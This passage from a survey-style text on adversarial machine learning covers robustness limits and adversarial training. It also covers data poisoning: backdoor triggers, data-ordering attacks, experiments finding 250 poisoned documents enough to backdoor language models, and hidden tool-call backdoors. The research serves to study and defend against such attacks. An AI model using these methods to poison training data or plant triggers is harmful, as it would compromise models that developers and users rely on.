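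Whether the bound is useful depends on U. If a class occupies only a tiny part of the space, its density there must be very high, and the bound drops below zero. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that robustness requires this kind of concentration. If a classifier has a worst-case risk of at most κ under changes of length ε, then at least one class has at least 1 − κ of its probability inside a region whose volume is at most C·e^(−nε), where C depends on the classifier.

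Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could concentrate in the same place. Pal and colleagues also proved that one does exist if each class has nearly all its probability in its own region and almost none within 2ε of another class's region, but the proof doesn't give a general way to train one. In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a single point on a sphere, with its density rising without limit towards that point, and the second class covers the rest. The inevitability bound is useless here, and cutting the sphere with a plane separates the classes robustly.

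Real images appear to meet the necessary condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* estimates the volume of a box around all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fills about e^(−0.8n) of a unit volume. With n = 3,072, U must be at least about 10¹⁰⁶⁷, and the bound by Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about changes shorter than about 28. Two images of this size with random pixels are typically only about 23 apart. The estimate is rough because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals, but even a large error would not change the conclusion. Nobody has been able to check the sufficient condition for photographs.

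The same researchers found that raising the resolution of the same pictures from 64 to 400 pixels a side made attacks easier. To fool an adversarially trained EfficientNet (a convolutional network) on 90% of the seed images it had labelled correctly, an attack needed only about a thirtieth of the mean squared change per value at the higher resolution. But the larger image has 39 times as many values. Multiplying the mean by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total length of the change, which was about 2.9 at 64 pixels and 3.2 at 400. The change was much harder to see at the higher resolution but no shorter, as the linear calculation would predict.

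High dimension thus makes attacks hard to notice and hard to find at random, but it does not by itself rule out a robust classifier. Richardson and Weiss's proofs about artificial images are consistent with this.

### Confidence far from the data

Another explanation is that attackers choose inputs unlike any training example. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers call this region the data manifold. Training examples all lie in it, so the network's behaviour elsewhere comes from its inductive bias.

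A ReLU network can be badly overconfident on inputs far from its training data. The network is made of linear pieces, and if someone multiplies an input by an ever larger number t, the input eventually stays within one piece. The class scores then change linearly with t, and so do the gaps between them. With two classes and a gap of 0.1t, the network's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1t)), which is 73% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the network, confidence approaches 100% in this way from almost any starting input.

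Pixel values have a maximum, so an attacker cannot move an image arbitrarily far, but networks can be confidently wrong at ordinary distances too. In the two-sphere task, the ReLU network confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the sphere of radius 1.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how much of image space a network accepts as a given class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until confidence passed 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most of the resulting images still looked like noise.

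They estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

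| Estimate | Inputs the network accepts | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |

CLIP gave similar results on larger images, which have 150,528 values each. Its participation ratio exceeded 135,000 and was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that this excess dimension causes adversarial examples, since a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. In their simplified model, the accepted set is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

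(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. In their simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, which means that the distance fell from about 22 to 7. Yet an attacker limited to 8/255 per value can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. The model gives the direction of the effect but does not explain why attacks can be so small.

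They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random images lay further from those manifolds. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, some samples that had started as noise turned into recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

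This is a correlation, and the method may have created part of it. Random noise varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a small change, the samples stay close to their random starting points and keep this spread, so the measured dimension will be high whatever the shape of the accepted set. A short distance could produce a high measured dimension as easily as the reverse. Adversarial training might also have changed both quantities separately, since none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. An experiment that lowered the dimension directly and then measured robustness would be better evidence of a cause.

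The comparison with people is also uneven. A person would still recognize a cat in a photograph after faint noise was added in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images people would call cats is therefore much larger than the set of natural cat photographs, whose dimension the researchers measured.

Not every adversarial example is an unfamiliar input. Gilmer and colleagues ran an attack that kept each point on its own sphere, within the region the training data came from, and still found errors. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 result by David Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would therefore miss some attacks.

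### Adversarial training and its price

The most direct defence is to minimize worst-case risk instead of average risk. In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters each training image to raise the loss, and a gradient step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. PGD usually takes ten small steps, and each needs its own gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

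Progress has been slow even on CIFAR-10's tiny images. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 74% by training on 300 million artificial images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They measured this accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record to 75.28% without further training. It records each internal channel's average over the training set and replaces values close to that average with the average itself. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can use them. The replaced values pass no gradient back to the attacker, so some of the 1.6-point gain could come from hampering gradient-based attacks. This is less likely to explain the whole gain, because AutoAttack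 includes one attack that doesn't use gradients.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed this model as the most robust for CIFAR-10, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The table gives the records that Amini and colleagues reported and how much accuracy on unaltered images robust models lost, on average, relative to ordinary models of the same or similar architecture.

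| Images | Limit per pixel value | Robust accuracy, MeanSparse | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

About half of Bunzel's architecture matches were approximate. The loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points when he kept only exact matches. These averages also include many older models, so they overstate the loss from the best current methods.

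Larger models and more data will probably not close the gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets that varied in size and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that 25,000 leading processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. The prediction assumes that training methods stay the same, and it extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the formula.

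People also score about 90% on the attacked images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. Many people, for example, no longer saw a horse in one altered horse image. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy on this test would have to give such images their original label anyway, which would make it excessively invariant in Jacobsen and colleagues' sense, because its output would stay the same after a change that made the label wrong.

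Adversarial training takes less computation with a single-step attack, but the network may learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one such method reached 61.6% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but 0% at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was still 84.9% at the higher limit, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would not reveal the failure.

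Newer single-step methods avoid the collapse more reliably. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a method that otherwise collapsed in about half of its runs. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed, and their average robust accuracy was 50.45%. The only better method in the comparison used several attack steps and several times as much compute.

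### Effects on other shifts

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes in S. For the malware detectors in the previous section, training against one attack gave little protection against the other. The guarantee that engineers tested also doesn't cover an attacker who replaces the background of a photograph, or who uses transfer or query attacks with a larger limit.

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also reduced errors in Gaussian noise, and that most of the gain in robustness to small changes came with this reduction. Its effect on reliance on shortcuts is less predictable. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier evidence that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on a shortcut, and analyses when this happens.

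Suppose the valid cue has an average strength of 1 and the shortcut has a strength of 2 in the examples where it holds. An attack that moves both by 0.5 against the correct label reduces them to 0.5 and 1.5. The shortcut goes from twice to three times as strong as the valid cue, so training on the altered data favours it more. If the valid cue starts out stronger, the same attack makes training favour the valid cue more.

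Wang and colleagues proved results of this kind for linear classifiers. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to alter the data, and trained a second classifier on the altered version. When the shortcut held in nearly all the training examples, attacks that limited the change to each input value increased reliance on whichever cue separated the classes more easily. When the shortcut was less dominant, these attacks often reduced reliance on it. Standard adversarial training behaved similarly in their experiments, which used only artificial data. Engineers usually don't know how strong each cue is in real images, so they would have to test separately for shortcuts after making a classifier robust to small changes.

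## When an attacker contributes training data

A poisoning attack changes the data a classifier learns from, whereas an evasion attack changes the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained. The poisoned classifier makes errors even if the learning rule is sound and works as designed, because the attacker has deliberately made the training set unrepresentative.

Take a classifier that assigns each number to the class with the nearer training average. Class A has 100 training points that average 0, and class B's points average 10, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker adds five points at 40 and labels them A. The average of A becomes

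(100 × 0 + 5 × 40) / 105 ≈ 1.9,

and the boundary moves to about 5.95. If both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the share of new B cases that the classifier mislabels rises from 0.6% to about 2.1%. Five points at 400 would move A's average to 19, past B's, and the classifier would label nearly everything B.

More genuine data would dilute this attack. If A had 10,000 genuine points, the five points at 40 would move its average by only 0.02. But dilution does not protect against every kind of poisoning.

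### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning attacks lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attack leaves that accuracy almost unchanged but makes the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two attacks on 8,000 MNIST training images. One attack gave randomly chosen images a wrong label. The other added a 3-by-3-pixel white square to the corner of images and labelled them all "0". The table gives results in percent with 20% of the training images poisoned.

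| Classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Triggered images labelled "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| Linear SVM | 84.0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 99.6 |
| Random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 100 |

Wrong labels clearly reduced the two linear classifiers' accuracy, so an ordinary test would give some warning. The backdoor worked almost every time but lowered accuracy by about one point at most. A held-out test can't reveal it because none of the test images contains the square. The lowest poisoning rate tested, 5%, meant 400 altered images, so these results don't show how few an attacker needs.

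### Data that teach only an easy cue

An attacker can also make data useless for training without changing any labels. People may want to do this to their own photographs to stop companies from training face recognition on them. Several methods do this by adding faint patterns to images. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the patterns had in common. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its pattern alone. It fitted more than 90% of the patterns from every method they examined, compared with 50% of the clean images.

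The patterns were therefore shortcuts, and simplicity bias led networks to learn them instead of the objects. To check that an easy cue was enough, Yu and colleagues generated artificial patterns in a few seconds, without using the images. Each class had its own cluster of patterns, which typically changed each pixel value by 6/255. After training on CIFAR-10 images with these patterns added, a ResNet-18 labelled 13.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.7% after normal training.

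The patterns had to suit the training procedure. They consisted of blocks of identical pixels, and when the researchers used patterns without blocks, random cropping and flipping during training made the attack ineffective.

The attack's effect also depends on how much clean data remains. When Yu and colleagues altered half the images in every class, the network reached 92.9% accuracy, about the same as the 92.4% it reached when trained on the clean half alone. The network learned almost nothing from the altered images, but they did little harm. Altering photographs therefore probably gives little protection to someone whose unaltered photographs are also in the training set.

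### Room for a second rule

A backdoored classifier has to store an extra rule without disturbing the original one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose that each input has two numbers, that the second is 0 in all ordinary data, and that the label is the sign of the first. The attacker takes inputs with a first number of 1, sets the second to 10 and labels them negative. The classifier

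f(x) = sign(x₁ − 0.2x₂)

fits all the data. It labels ordinary inputs as before, because x₂ is 0, but an input of (1, 10) gives 1 − 2 = −1. If ordinary inputs had filled the whole plane, any weight on x₂ would have changed some of their labels.

An attacker has the same opportunity with MNIST, because its corner pixels are almost always black. Even a linear classifier can give those pixels large weights without changing its predictions on ordinary digits.

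Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier could assign any labels while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity is at least 1 for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is 0. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is proportional to

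(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where V measures the richness of the set of candidate functions, δ is the probability that the attack fails, and ε is the share of triggered inputs allowed to escape. The number of clean examples does not appear. Clean data can't dilute the attack because they contain no triggered inputs, so nothing in them contradicts the attacker's rule.

The theorem assumes that some candidate function fits both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly and that training finds such a function. A learner with a stronger inductive bias may resist the attack. Manoj and Blum proved that if the trigger changes inputs by less than the margin between the classes, a linear classifier that must keep that margin cannot fit enough poisoned data for the attack to succeed, and its failure to fit the data shows that something is wrong.

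### Changing only the order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which someone who controls the storage system or the data-loading software chooses the order of the training data, leaving every example and label intact. The attack exploits the fact that stochastic gradient descent relies on each batch being a random sample of the training set, which engineers rarely check.

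Order matters because each gradient depends on the steps before it. After two steps from θ, the parameters are approximately

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches at θ, and H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives for the second batch. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term unchanged but replaces H₂g₁ with H₁g₂. The difference is small for one pair, but an attacker can make such differences accumulate over thousands of steps.

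The attacker trained a small surrogate model alongside the target and sorted the data by the surrogate's loss. Reordering whole batches lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting individual images, so that each batch contained images with similar losses, reduced accuracy to roughly that of random guessing. On news articles, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than one point, but sorting individual articles lowered it by up to 34 points.

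Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images, by choosing images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger. When the attacker had full access to the model, one trigger worked on 91% of images, but another of similar size worked on only 34%, compared with about 10% by chance. This version repeats some images and omits others, so it changes the sample as well as the order.

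### Why 250 documents were enough

If clean data do not dilute a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, using training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

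One hundred such documents did not plant the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required.

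They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution by the extra clean data. Manoj and Blum's formula explains why the clean data need not matter. But the formula contains V, which usually grows with model size, so it does not predict that a larger model needs no more poison.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer another mechanism, which they derived for a classifier. They compared a linear classifier with a single neuron that can also learn a squared feature. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the strength of the trigger. The effect of the trigger on the output grows like πα² in the linear classifier and like πα⁴ in the neuron, because the neuron learns to detect the trigger and then squares its response. For a fixed success rate, the attacker therefore needs

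α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it.

Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear case but only 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. Experiments using statistics from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 closely matched both predictions. This explains why rare poison is more effective than linear theory suggests, but not why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned share fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest language model to the largest. The feature-learning formula would then require a trigger 2.2 times as strong, but they used the same kind of trigger throughout.

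A classifier can be vulnerable even when only a small percentage of its training data is poisoned. The figure of 250 does not apply to every task, because the number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the model must learn. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach a four-billion-parameter language model hidden calls to software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only at about 1,000. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), poisoning 1% to 2% of the data was enough for near-perfect success on film reviews, while poisoning 10% gave a success rate of only about 60% on hate speech.

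The result also does not cover poisoning without a trigger, where the poisoned data has to compete with clean data on the same inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's general loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text that promotes one product or person over another. In a small model, raising the poisoned share from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the shift in preference from 3 to 19 points.

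Later training can weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly reduced the success of one backdoor, but did not test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the propaganda experiments, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but under 15% in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

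### Poisoning a drift detector

Malware detectors need regular retraining, which gives attackers repeated chances to contribute data. Some companies use a drift detector to choose which new files an analyst should examine and add to the training set. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and keep their files off the analyst's list. Yang and colleagues tested this setup with Windows and Android files, a neural-network classifier and two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. The analyst examined the 500 files the detector ranked most unusual.

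The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and used surrogates to find one change that would make any malware look harmless. The change could only add to a file's features, since removing any might break the program. For Windows files, only 17 of 2,381 features were safe to change.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone, where success on Windows malware rose from 78% at the smallest limit to 100% at the largest. But with CADE, success could fall as the change grew. CADE compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the centre of each class. A large change made the malware unlike anything in the training set, so it ended up far from both centres. Transcendent, which measures distance from the decision boundary, was sometimes easier to evade with large changes, because a file far from the boundary on the harmless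 side looks typical by that measure.

Yang and colleagues poisoned the training data by adding the same change to harmless files with correct labels, so that the retrained classifier would associate that change with harmless software. With 50 changeable features, the attack's success rate against the Android classifier rose from 72% without poisoning to 88% with 4,000 poisoned files. At the largest feature limit for Windows files, the change already worked every time without poisoning, so the 100% success rate after poisoning is little evidence of the poison's effect.

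Adding more poisoned files could also make the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together. CADE's network has to reconstruct each file from a compressed representation, so it must keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. When many of them crowded around the centre of the harmless class, the network moved files with the trigger further away, where they looked unusual again. This effect was strongest in a small network with limited capacity. The effect is not a reliable defence, because it is a side effect of one detector's design and an attacker can avoid it by using fewer poisoned files.

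### Filtering, robust statistics and provenance

The most common defence is to remove poisoned examples before or during training. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, filtering out enough of the poison and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly the same problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) explains that filtering can work because a small number of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in a shared direction, which a filter can look for.

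Spectral signatures, a well-known filter, flags training examples that stand out along the directions in which a network's internal responses vary most. *RPP* (2026) reports that the filter caught 93% of images poisoned with a simple patch and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones. If 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, it would leave about 35 of them and discard about 2,800 clean images. Whether 35 are enough for a backdoor depends on the attack. The filter caught only 12% of images poisoned by Narcissus, an attack that keeps the labels correct.

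Backdoors are harder to detect when a smaller share of the training data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that backdoor detectors did much worse at low poisoning rates than they had in their original papers, which used much higher rates. This is a serious weakness if an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, because their share of the data falls as datasets grow.

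Some defences use the speed at which networks learn easy cues. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a method that adds a side branch during training to absorb the backdoor before the main network learns it. When only 1% of the data was poisoned, the branch also absorbed some useful cues that were just as easy to learn, and ordinary accuracy fell. Trimmed-loss training instead assumes that poisoned examples are harder to fit, and repeatedly keeps the examples with the lowest loss. If the network learns the trigger early, this method could keep the poisoned examples.

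A defender may also be able to learn the trigger. In tests on language models, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) found that a defender with labelled examples needed about as many examples to learn the trigger as the attacker needed to plant it. The hard part is finding inputs that set off the backdoor.

Robust statistics limit how far a few extreme values can move an estimate. In the two-class example, using medians instead of averages would reduce the boundary's shift from 0.95 to about 0.06. But a rule that ignores extreme values also ignores rare genuine ones. Halder and colleagues analysed this trade-off for data in which rare examples contain much of the information. A higher cut-off keeps more of these examples but gives each poisoned example more influence. Robust averages also need a mostly clean sample, which Yu and colleagues' fully altered training sets did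 not provide, and they offer little protection against a backdoor that leaves the averages of ordinary features almost unchanged.

Provenance records show where each training example came from and whether anyone has changed it, so defenders don't have to recognize poison by its appearance. Large web datasets often lack these records. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images, for about $60. The attack works because the dataset lists web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curators have checked it. A digital fingerprint of each file would expose the swap, but not a file that was already poisoned when the curators collected it.

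Records of the files alone would not expose the data-order attacks either, because those attacks used only genuine examples. Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that developers should also be able to show the source of the randomness used to select their batches.
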